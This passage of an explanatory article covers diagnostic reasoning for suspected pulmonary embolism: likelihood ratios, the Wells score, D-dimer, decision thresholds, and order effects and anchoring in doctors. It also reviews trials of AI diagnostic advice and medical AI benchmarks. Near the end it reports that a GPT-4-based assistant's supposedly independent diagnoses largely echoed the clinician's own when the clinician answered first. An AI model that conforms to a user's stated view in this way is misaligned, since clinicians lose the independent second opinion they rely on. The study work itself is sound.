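Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. For a patient who starts at 20%, a negative result gives odds of 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031, or a probability of about 3%. A positive result gives odds of 0.40, or about 28%. The negative result changes the probability far more than the positive one, so doctors use D-dimer mainly to exclude an embolism.

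Patients' answers and examination findings also have likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 means the finding is equally common with and without the disease, so it does not change the probability. Pain on breathing in has a ratio close to 1 for distinguishing pneumonia from embolism.

### Before and after looking at the leg

A doctor can estimate the pretest probability by judgement or with a score. The best-known score for embolism is the Wells score. The current American guideline on embolism (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) lists the score's seven items.

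| Item | Points | Leg not yet examined | Calf found swollen and tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Embolism more likely than other diagnoses | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Surgery in the past four weeks, or three days of immobility | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
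| Total | | 3 | 6 |

On the two-level version of the score, an embolism is "unlikely" at 4 points or fewer and "likely" above that, so the calf finding moves the woman from one group to the other. In the Christopher study, a large Dutch study from 2006, about 12% of the "unlikely" patients and 37% of the "likely" ones had an embolism. Using those figures as the starting probabilities for the D-dimer test described above gives four possible results.

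| | Leg not yet examined | Calf found swollen and tender |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blood test | 12% | 37% |
| After a negative D-dimer | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| After a positive D-dimer | 18% | 48% |

For a negative result, a probability of 12% is odds of 0.136, and multiplying by 0.125 gives odds of 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. A probability of 37% is odds of 0.587, and the same multiplication gives odds of 0.073, or a probability of 6.8%.

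Creager and colleagues put the accepted failure rate for ruling out embolism at 2%. If nobody has looked at the woman's calf, a negative D-dimer blood test lowers her estimated risk of embolism below that limit. Once the doctor knows about the calf, the same result leaves her risk at more than three times the limit. The woman then needs a scan whether the blood test is positive or negative, so there is little reason to do the blood test.

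Real patients show a similar gap. Gibson, Sohne and colleagues (2008), in *The importance of clinical probability assessment in interpreting a normal d-dimer*, used data on 1,722 people with a suspected embolism, of whom 563 had a normal D-dimer. Within three months, doctors had confirmed clots in 1.1% of the "unlikely" patients with a normal result and in 9.3% of the "likely" ones. The 9.3% figure comes from only 86 patients, but even the low end of its uncertainty range, 4.8%, is well above 2%. The rate for all 563 was 2.3%, which looks almost acceptable only because it combines the two groups. Gibson and colleagues advise doctors to examine the patient and judge the probability before considering the D-dimer result, so that a normal result does not influence their judgement.

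MDedge's *Looking beyond the D-dimer* describes a patient whose score changed in the same way as the breathless woman's. Her Wells score was 3 and her D-dimer was negative, so doctors ruled out an embolism. Her symptoms continued, and later her right calf began to hurt, which raised her score to 6. An ultrasound of the leg found nothing, but her D-dimer was now positive and a CT scan showed two small clots in her left lung.

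### How far to trust the score

The sheet can't record that a leg hasn't been examined, so before the examination the woman scores 3, the same as a patient whose leg was found to be normal. Her real probability must be somewhat above 12%, because some patients like her will turn out to have a swollen calf. If one in five did, the right figure would be 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 12% = 17%. The examples below use 12% for simplicity.

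The second item in the score, whether the doctor thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis, is a matter of opinion. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* criticises the score for giving this item so much weight. A doctor who thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis after seeing the calf would add 3 more points, making 9. In *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer*, a study at a New York hospital, two reviewers scored the same patients and disagreed in 24% of cases about whether embolism was "likely" or "unlikely".

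Where both reviewers agreed, 10.1% of the "unlikely" and 29.4% of the "likely" patients had an embolism, close to the 12% and 37% used here. But *The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* reported almost no difference between the two groups, at 18.5% and 19%. All 353 patients in that study had a scan, so doctors had already selected the patients they were worried about, which left smaller differences in risk for the score to detect. Even so, a hospital can't assume that published probabilities apply to its own patients.

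Doctors also disagree about whether someone like the woman should have a D-dimer test. Wauthier, Favresse and colleagues (2022), in *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls*, say that "likely" patients don't need one and should go straight to a scan. Creager and colleagues set the threshold for skipping the test at a probability of 50%, which is above the woman's 37%. They also list a three-level version of the score, on which 6 points is only "moderate" and 9 is "high". So one matter of opinion, worth 3 points, can decide whether she has a blood test or a scan. The 6.8% probability that remains after a negative result, and the 9.3% that Gibson and colleagues observed, are good reasons to scan her anyway.

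In a newer method called YEARS, the cut-off for the blood test depends on the clinical findings. The doctor considers whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, whether she is coughing up blood, and whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. If all three answers are no, a D-dimer level below 1,000 micrograms per litre rules out an embolism. If any answer is yes, the level has to be below 500. If the woman's level is 700, a doctor who thinks heart failure is most likely and has not examined her leg would rule out an embolism, while one who has seen the calf would send her for a scan.

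Wauthier and colleagues reported that well under 2% of the patients in whom the YEARS method ruled out an embolism turned out to have a clot. But an overall figure can hide a higher rate among "likely" patients, as it did in Gibson's data. *Safety and efficiency of diagnostic strategies for ruling out PE*, which pools data on individual patients from many studies, found that cut-offs tied to pretest probability avoided the most scans. Their predicted failure rate was also the highest, but still acceptable.

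### What surgery does to the blood test

The hip replacement makes an embolism more likely and the D-dimer harder to interpret. The body forms and breaks down clots as a wound heals, so D-dimer can be high after an operation even when there is no clot in the lungs. *Treatment and analysis of a case of pulmonary embolism with pulmonary infarction*, a report on a patient who had just had haemorrhoid surgery, lists infection, inflammation and injury as other causes of a high D-dimer. Wauthier and colleagues add cancer, pregnancy and age.

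Suppose the test's specificity falls from 40% to 10% among people who have recently had surgery. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. The woman would very probably test positive, but that result would raise her probability only from 37% to 38%.

Specificity can be even lower. *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department* found a specificity of 4% among 979 emergency patients. By its figures, a positive result raised the probability of embolism from about 16.5% to 17%. A negative result was still useful, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15, but only about 34 patients had one.

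Part of the problem is age, so many hospitals now raise the cut-off for patients over 50 to ten times their age. For the 62-year-old woman, the cut-off would be 620 micrograms per litre instead of 500. In the same study, the age-adjusted cut-off raised specificity to 11.8% but lowered sensitivity from 99.4% to 97.5%.

Sensitivity varies as well. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for a sensitivity of at least 95% from tests that doctors use to exclude a clot. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* found a sensitivity of 87.4% among 1,316 patients, and 2.6% of those with a negative result had an embolism. Doctors in the study had not routinely recorded a Wells score or a similar score, so some patients with negative results may have been ones who should have gone straight to a scan.

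Most studies of D-dimer left out people who were already taking anticoagulants, medicines that prevent clotting. Many patients take one for weeks after a hip replacement, so the doctor needs to know whether the patient is on an anticoagulant before relying on a negative result.

### When to test, treat or stop

A doctor who has a probability of 6.8% or 37% still has to decide what to do. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to get from a probability to a decision.

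The simplest case is one in which no more tests are available and the doctor must either treat or not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at this probability:

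treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

Suppose the benefit of treating a real embolism is nine times the harm of treating someone without one. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A patient who dreads bleeding might count that harm double, which halves the ratio to 4.5 and raises the threshold to about 18%.

When a test is available, there are two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because too many of the positive results would be false. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because too many of the negative results would be false. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result. If T is the harm done by the test itself, the formulas are:

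- testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]
- test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

*The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography* cites a sensitivity of 96 to 100% and a specificity of 89 to 98% for CT scans of the lung arteries. With a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 95%, and invented values of H = 1, B = 9 and T = 0.15, the thresholds are 2.3% and 61%. The woman should have a scan if her probability of disease is 6.8%, 37% or 48%, but not if it is 1.7%. A more harmful or less accurate test would raise the lower threshold and reduce the upper one, and a bad enough test would never be worth ordering.

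In practice, doctors also scan patients well above 61%, because treatment usually lasts at least three months and the scan can show how much strain the heart is under or reveal a different cause of the breathlessness. The model leaves out these reasons. The simple treatment threshold fits the advice for when a scan has to wait. GPnotebook's *diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* recommends starting an anticoagulant at once in a "likely" patient if a scan is not immediately available. At 37%, the woman is far above a treatment threshold of 10%.

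Doctors rarely use the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the points at which doctors treat. One explanation they give is that doctors and patients may not weigh benefits and harms equally. Another is that people have applied the formula to problems it doesn't fit, such as deciding how long to continue treatment to prevent a second clot. In that case, a new clot is both the diagnosis and the bad outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, so the classic formula counts it twice.

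### What a test is worth

The table uses the same invented numbers to show how much a scan is worth at different probabilities of a clot. It gives the expected gain over doing nothing, where one unit is the harm from treating one person who has no clot.

| Probability of embolism | Treat without a scan | Scan, and treat if positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | −0.83 | −0.05 |
| 6.8% | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.20 | 0.84 |
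| 37% | 2.70 | 3.02 |
| 70% | 6.00 | 5.88 |

At a 37% chance of a clot, for example, treating without a scan gains 0.37 × 9 and loses 0.63 × 1, for a net gain of 2.70. With a scan, the doctor treats 96% of the people with clots and 5% of those without, which raises the net gain to 3.17. Subtracting the scan's harm leaves 3.02.

The value of the scan is the difference between the best the doctor can do with it and without it. That value is 0.32 when the probability of disease is 37%, and 0.64 when it is 12%. The scan helps the patient at 12% more because 12% is close to the treatment threshold, where a doctor without a scan is most likely to make the wrong choice. At 1.7% and 70%, the scan does slightly more harm than good.

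Even an accurate test has no value if its result can't change what the doctor does next. When the probability of embolism is 37%, the doctor would order a scan whether the D-dimer was positive or negative. At 12%, a negative result would let the patient avoid the scan. Of 1,000 such patients, 120 have an embolism. The D-dimer is negative in 6 of them and in 352 of the other 880, so 358 patients avoid a scan. With the numbers above, the benefit of avoiding those scans and the false alarms they would cause outweighs the harm of missing 6 clots by only about 0.02 units per patient. The blood test is worthwhile only if its own burden is smaller than that.

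Considering only the next test can mislead, because two tests may together change a decision that neither would change alone. For example, doctors don't treat an embolism on a positive D-dimer alone. The test is useful only because it helps them decide whether to order a scan.

### Whether the order changes the answer

Suppose the doctor finds both a swollen calf and a negative D-dimer. The swollen calf alone raises the probability from 12% to 37%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3, its likelihood ratio in this example. If the doctor examines the calf first, the probability rises from 12% to 37% and then falls to 6.8%. If the blood test comes first, it falls to 1.7% and then rises to 6.8%.

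The answer is the same because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. This also holds when one finding affects the other, as long as the second likelihood ratio takes the first finding into account. The chance of finding both A and B in someone with the disease is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, which equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B. An ideal reasoner with complete evidence therefore reaches the same probability whatever order the evidence arrives in. Doctors often depart from this ideal, as the next section explains.

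But this argument holds only if all the evidence arrives, and in a consultation the order of the steps affects which evidence the doctor gets. A doctor who orders the D-dimer first gets a probability of 1.7% and may stop looking for an embolism. If so, nobody examines the leg, and the probability never rises to 6.8%. A doctor who examines the leg first orders a scan. Both may have followed their rules correctly. A full-case test removes this difference because the written case already includes the calf finding.

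The cost of a diagnosis depends on the order too. If doctors start with the blood test, 358 of the 1,000 patients at 12% avoid a scan, and if they start with the scan, none do. It usually makes sense to begin with steps that are cheap, safe and likely to change the plan. Looking at both legs takes less than a minute and does no harm. In the table above, leaving the woman unscanned at 6.8% gives up 0.39 units, more than twice the harm of the scan. (Some AI benchmarks also charge for each test, and a later section describes them.)

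Many findings are related, so a doctor can't simply multiply the published likelihood ratios. Suppose swelling and tenderness of the calf each have a ratio of 3. Treating them as independent gives a ratio of 9, which would raise the woman's probability of a clot from 12% to 55%. But the same clot, or the same operation, often causes both. If their combined ratio is really 4, the correct probability is 35%. The error grows with each related finding the doctor adds.

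The Wells score has a similar overlap. A swollen calf adds 3 points as a sign of a clot in the leg, and may add 3 more if it leads the doctor to judge embolism the most likely diagnosis. A score can allow for this on average if its developers fit all the items together on the same patients, but a doctor who uses ratios from separate studies doesn't get that adjustment.

### Testing widely

Most people who have a given test do not have the disease. Creager and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of patients whom doctors evaluate for an embolism have one. This is a problem with running every test at the start, even though a full set of findings would let the doctor ignore the order in which they came.

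With the accuracy used above, a positive scan raises a 37% chance of embolism to 92%, but a 1.7% chance to only 25%. In *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism*, 66 of 405 scans appeared to show an embolism, but an expert panel agreed that five of these were false alarms. The five included both patients who had a positive scan after a negative D-dimer.

A harmless blood test can lead to a scan that carries risks. If doctors measured D-dimer in 1,000 people with a 1% chance of embolism, about 600 would test positive, and fewer than 10 of those would have a clot. To avoid unnecessary scans, doctors can use the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC), a list of eight items for deciding not to test. Creager and colleagues apply it to patients whose probability of embolism is already below 15%. Those who meet all eight criteria, including being under 50 and having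 no recent surgery, need neither a blood test nor a scan. The breathless woman already fails the criteria for age, pulse and recent surgery before anyone examines her calf.

Kline and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of PERC*, warn that speculative testing produces many negative scans in young people, and that the radiation may raise their risk of cancer. They suggest that doctors may test so much partly because they fear being sued for missing a pulmonary embolism. According to *Diagnostic Blood Biomarkers for Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, scans find an embolism in only 8 to 25% of patients referred for them, and researchers have judged 32 to 55% of scans unnecessary.

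Broad testing also produces findings that nobody was looking for. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who has 20 unrelated tests therefore has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result. Real blood tests are often related, so the true figure is lower, but each abnormal result may still lead to repeat tests, scans and worry. Scans also produce unexpected findings, such as the small lump in the lung mentioned earlier. Some of these findings save lives, but many lead to more tests that show the patient has nothing wrong.

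In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than a few unnecessary tests. The PERC evaluation notes that patients whose doctors diagnose an embolism late do worse. Wauthier and colleagues put the laboratory's processing time for a D-dimer at 15 to 40 minutes and suggest that results should be back within an hour. A stable patient can wait that long before the doctor chooses the next test, but if the patient's blood pressure is falling, waiting for each result in turn could be fatal. Serious disease is also more likely in someone that ill, so a larger share of positive results will be true. The patient may also be unable to give the history that would normally narrow the choice of tests.

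This argument is stronger for some tests than for others. Blood samples and heart tracings are quick and do almost no harm, so staff lose little by doing several at once. A CT scan takes a sick patient away from the resuscitation area and exposes them to radiation and injected dye. An ultrasound of the heart can be done at the bedside, and Creager and colleagues say it detects embolism better in patients with failing circulation than in others. But the ultrasound's specificity is only 64%, so they still want a dedicated scan to confirm the diagnosis.

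Early testing can also fit with Gibson's advice to judge the probability first. Staff can draw blood when the patient arrives, as they did in the Boston waiting room. The doctor can then examine the patient and write down a Wells score before looking at the result.

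## How the order of information misleads doctors

Doctors can reach different conclusions when the same findings arrive in a different order, although an ideal reasoner would not. Researchers call the main errors anchoring, premature closure and recency.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early impression or information. *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) describes a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of numbers in front of volunteers, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

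*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats it as a defining feature of anchoring that even a number unrelated to the question, like the one from the wheel, can shift an estimate. Early information about a patient, however, is usually relevant. The breathless woman's known heart failure does make heart failure a likelier cause of her symptoms, so a doctor goes wrong only by giving it too much weight, which is much harder to prove than the influence of a wheel.

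Suppose a triage nurse introduces her as a patient with heart failure. A doctor who anchors on this might find the swollen calf but raise the probability of an embolism from 12% to only 20%, when the finding justifies 37%. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before finding out enough. A doctor who does this might give her a drug to remove excess fluid and never look at her legs.

Recency means giving more weight to the information that came last. If the woman has a swollen calf and a negative D-dimer, the probability of an embolism should be 6.8%. A doctor prone to recency would estimate more than 6.8% if the calf finding came last, and less if the D-dimer result did.

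### The same findings in a different order

In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent a written case to 400 randomly chosen family physicians and got 315 usable replies. The case described a young woman with pain when passing urine, whose history and examination supported a urinary infection but whose laboratory results did not. One group of physicians read the history and examination first, and the other read the laboratory results first. Both groups estimated the probability of an infection after each step. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives the average estimates.

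| | History and examination first | Laboratory results first |
|---|---|---|
| After the complaint | 67% | 67% |
| After the first set of findings | 78% | 44% |
| After both sets | 51% | 59% |

The two groups read the same case, but their final estimates of the probability of infection differed by eight points. Physicians gave the history and examination more weight when these came last. The averages suggest that they also gave the laboratory results more weight when those came last, since the results multiplied the odds of infection by about 0.29, compared with 0.39 when they came first. But a doctor who prescribes antibiotics at any probability above 40% would have treated this woman whichever order the information came in.

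In Chapman, Bergus and Elstein's *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal CT scan of the head. They estimated the probability of a transient ischaemic attack (a short interruption of the brain's blood supply) and of a brain tumour. They thought the attack less likely when they read about the lung cancer at the end of the case than at the beginning.

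A theory by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn predicted that people who revise their estimate after each piece of information would favour what they read last (recency), while people who give a single estimate at the end would favour what they read first. Chapman and colleagues tested both methods and found recency with each, in both more and less experienced physicians.

In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995), family physicians assessed a patient who had an old illness and a new symptom. One group read the past medical history first, and the other read it last. Those who read it first thought it much less significant, and the groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis. Both groups erred most in estimating how likely the disease was before any test, and less in judging the tests' accuracy and revising their opinions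 after the results.

These results may be compatible with the worry about anchoring, even though doctors who discount what they learn first should make too little of the woman's heart failure. The physicians in these experiments read every finding, but a doctor who would overrate the last finding on a page might, with a real patient, stop looking before reaching the one that would have changed the diagnosis.

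The cause of recency is less clear. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* uses mathematics from quantum theory but makes no claim about the physics of the brain. Its model assumes that a doctor considers the history from one point of view and the laboratory results from another, and cannot keep every combination of the two in mind. Changing the point of view changes the belief, so the order matters. The model fitted the judgements of 291 people reading fictitious criminal cases better than two rival models, though a good fit doesn't prove that doctors think this way.

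### Seeing signs that fit the diagnosis

An early diagnosis can also change what doctors see. LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman (2002) studied this in *Believing is seeing*, and LeBlanc's earlier thesis describes experiments on the same question in detail. Twenty medical students and 20 trainee family doctors looked at head-and-shoulders photographs of eight patients. Each photograph was a classic example of the patient's disease and came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct for half of the patients and plausible but wrong for the others. The participants listed every clinically important sign they could see.

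| Share of possible signs that participants reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Students: signs of the correct disease | 49% | 35% |
| Students: signs of the wrong disease | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Trainee doctors: signs of the correct disease | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Trainee doctors: signs of the wrong disease | 8.4% | 23.8% |

Suggesting a wrong diagnosis made people miss real signs and report ones that experts said were absent. Students who had liver cancer in mind were more likely to mistake a man's tan for jaundice, although the whites of his eyes were not yellow. They were also more likely to mistake a boy's mumps for the rounded face typical of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder, when they had that disease in mind.

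Participants had strong reasons to favour the suggested diagnosis, because they were told to look for the features that would have led to it and the history supported it. Even so, participants with a wrong suggestion reported a larger share of the real signs than of the false ones. A correct suggestion helped participants, which is a good reason for doctors to form hypotheses early.

More experience may not solve the problem. LeBlanc describes a study in which students, trainees and cardiologists read heart tracings less accurately with a misleading history than with none. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) similarly found that the histories that came with difficult chest films affected which features radiologists reported, as well as their diagnoses.

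A second suggestion does not easily undo the first. When LeBlanc offered students a competing diagnosis afterwards, it strongly affected their conclusions but did not lead them to reinterpret the signs. A doctor sure that the breathless woman has heart failure might look at her legs, see a little fluid in both, and write that down. A colleague who later suggests an embolism would find nothing in the notes to support it.

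### Heart failure on the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for anchoring among emergency physicians. They used records of 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with known heart failure who came in short of breath. Before the physician saw each patient, a triage nurse recorded a brief reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases.

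The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for factors such as age, a fast pulse, earlier clots, recent surgery and the severity of the heart failure.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Any test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
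| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most for the argument. Embolism rates after 30 days were about the same whether or not nurses had mentioned heart failure. If nurses had mentioned it mainly in patients who were unlikely to have an embolism, physicians would have been right to test those patients less, and fewer of them would have turned out to have one. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention of heart failure probably led physicians to look for embolisms less and find them later.

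Nobody assigned the notes at random, though, and the records lack some of the most important facts, such as whether the patient had a swollen leg or had coughed up blood. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart failure was back, and the physician might have anchored on the patient's words without reading the note. Ly and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

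The figures for embolism also depend on very few patients. In the unadjusted data, physicians diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.05% of the roughly 4,400 visits with notes that mentioned heart failure, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed about ten. The 30-day comparison is imprecise too, since the true rate after a mention of heart failure could be anywhere from a fifth lower to a third higher than in the other group.

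Even when the note didn't mention heart failure, emergency physicians found only about a fifth of the embolisms that doctors diagnosed within 30 days. So the note's wording can explain only a small part of the delay, as Ly and colleagues also say. Their patients were almost all men and averaged 72 years old, so the effect might be different in a woman of 62.

In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to criticism from Aberegg and Graham, Ly and Song agree that earlier research on anchoring used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments would help settle the matter. Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the patient's symptoms at triage instead of a diagnosis. This might work for a stable patient, but staff giving fluid to a collapsed patient would still need to know about any heart failure.

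### What goes wrong in missed diagnoses

Other researchers start with known missed diagnoses and look for what went wrong. In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) reviewed 190 errors, which they found by searching records for patients who had unexpectedly returned or gone into hospital within two weeks of seeing a primary care doctor. Something had gone wrong in the consultation in 79% of cases. There were problems with the history in 56% of all cases, with the examination in 47% and with ordering tests in 57%, and many cases had more than one of these problems. Pneumonia and worsening heart failure were among the diagnoses doctors missed most often, so heart failure is not always the first diagnosis they reach.

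Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, studied 100 errors. They found faults in the doctor's thinking or data gathering in 74% of cases and faults in the organisation, such as poor communication, in 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon. Later writers sometimes overstate this kind of finding. *You Only Find What You Look for*, an article about a patient misdiagnosed during the COVID-19 pandemic, attributes close to 75% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine to cognitive biases, but Graber's 74% also includes mistakes that aren't biases, such as a poorly done examination.

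*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a registry study of patients whom emergency departments sent to ordinary wards but who needed intensive care within 48 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias in the 2019 cases where the diagnoses did not agree.

These reviewers generally knew how the case had ended. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects such reviews by asking physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases. The physicians identified about twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong as when it implied that it was right. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Reviewers who know that the first diagnosis was wrong can therefore label it "anchoring" even if it was a reasonable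 guess at the time.

A label like premature closure may also hide a gap in knowledge. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor sends her home with treatment for heart failure, and she returns with an embolism. The doctor may have stopped thinking too soon, or may not have known how much a hip replacement raises the risk of a clot. The notes would look the same in either case. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that missing knowledge explains many errors that others attribute to bias, and that both slow, analytical thinking and quick intuition produce errors. Graber's reviewers rarely blamed missing knowledge, but it is hard to detect from a patient's record.

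The two explanations call for different remedies. If bias is the main problem, teaching doctors to recognise it should reduce errors. Norman and colleagues report that such teaching has not reduced errors, but that exercises that make doctors use and reorganise what they know have brought small but consistent gains.

Deliberate reflection is one such exercise. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and any expected findings that are absent, then does the same for the alternatives. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested this with 36 trainees in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. Second-year trainees did worse on cases that resembled ones they had just seen, and reflection improved their diagnoses. For the breathless woman, the doctor would list the calf finding as evidence against heart failure, but only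 if someone had examined her calf.

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) found a similar limit to checklists in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* In their study, 191 trainees examined a simulator that reproduced the signs of heart disease, then checked their diagnosis against a list. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, and almost all the gain came from trainees who were allowed to examine the simulator again.

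### Advice from a computer, early and late

Doctors usually use reflection and checklists after they have a diagnosis in mind. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether help works better before that point. They gave 297 British GPs nine simulated patients on a computer. Each GP read a short introduction and then asked for further findings. One group received no help. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. A third gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the conditions that their questions had not excluded.

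GPs without help were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69%, and those with the late list in 65%. The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. GPs who saw it did not ask for more information or take longer. One of the nine patients had a pulmonary embolism that could easily be mistaken for a chest infection.

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 150 doctors in Greece and found a larger benefit from the early list. As in Britain, doctors who received the late list rarely changed their minds, which fits premature closure. But the British results are stronger evidence that an early list is better than no list than that it is better than a late one, because the ranges of uncertainty for the early and late lists (69% and 65%) overlap.

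The team then built the early list into GPs' record software and tested it with actors as patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs diagnosed correctly in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58.3% with it. They did not order significantly more tests with the list. The GPs always used the list in their second session, so practice could have explained the gain, but their accuracy did not improve within either session.

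In the online trials, the correct diagnosis was always on the list. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied the effect of wrong advice. Automation bias means relying too readily on a machine's output. In 2025, the researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

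Across all six cases, physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. If the errors did no harm on the three cases without them, scores on the other three must have been about 23 points lower than with error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Doctors would also expect a good system to make errors in far fewer than half of cases. Its advice could therefore be safer on average, but its occasional errors could be harder to notice.

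A warning beside the advice can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Again, the advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Some physicians saw only the advice. Others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher.

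Doctors could commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

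The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a diagnosis but give the AI only the findings.

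## Testing AI on cases released in fixed stages

The leading language models now get almost the same score on MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in full and offers four possible answers. In April 2026, Vals AI's *MedQA*, a public league table, ranked OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, GPT 5.1 second with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview third with 96.37%. o1 came out in December 2024, well before the other two, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is better. The standard test set has 1,273 questions, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), so the gap between first and third place is about two questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

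Even small models now do well. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared fourteen models and found that Qwen 3.5 9B beat the 86.1% that the much larger GPT-4 scored in 2023. Near-perfect scores are harder to reach on other question sets. On MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, the best model still does worse than experts. On PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, the best score has risen only from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6%.

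High scores on full cases make MedQA more useful for staged tests. If a model can solve nearly every case after reading the whole text, any mistakes it makes at earlier stages are unlikely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

### How MINT releases a case

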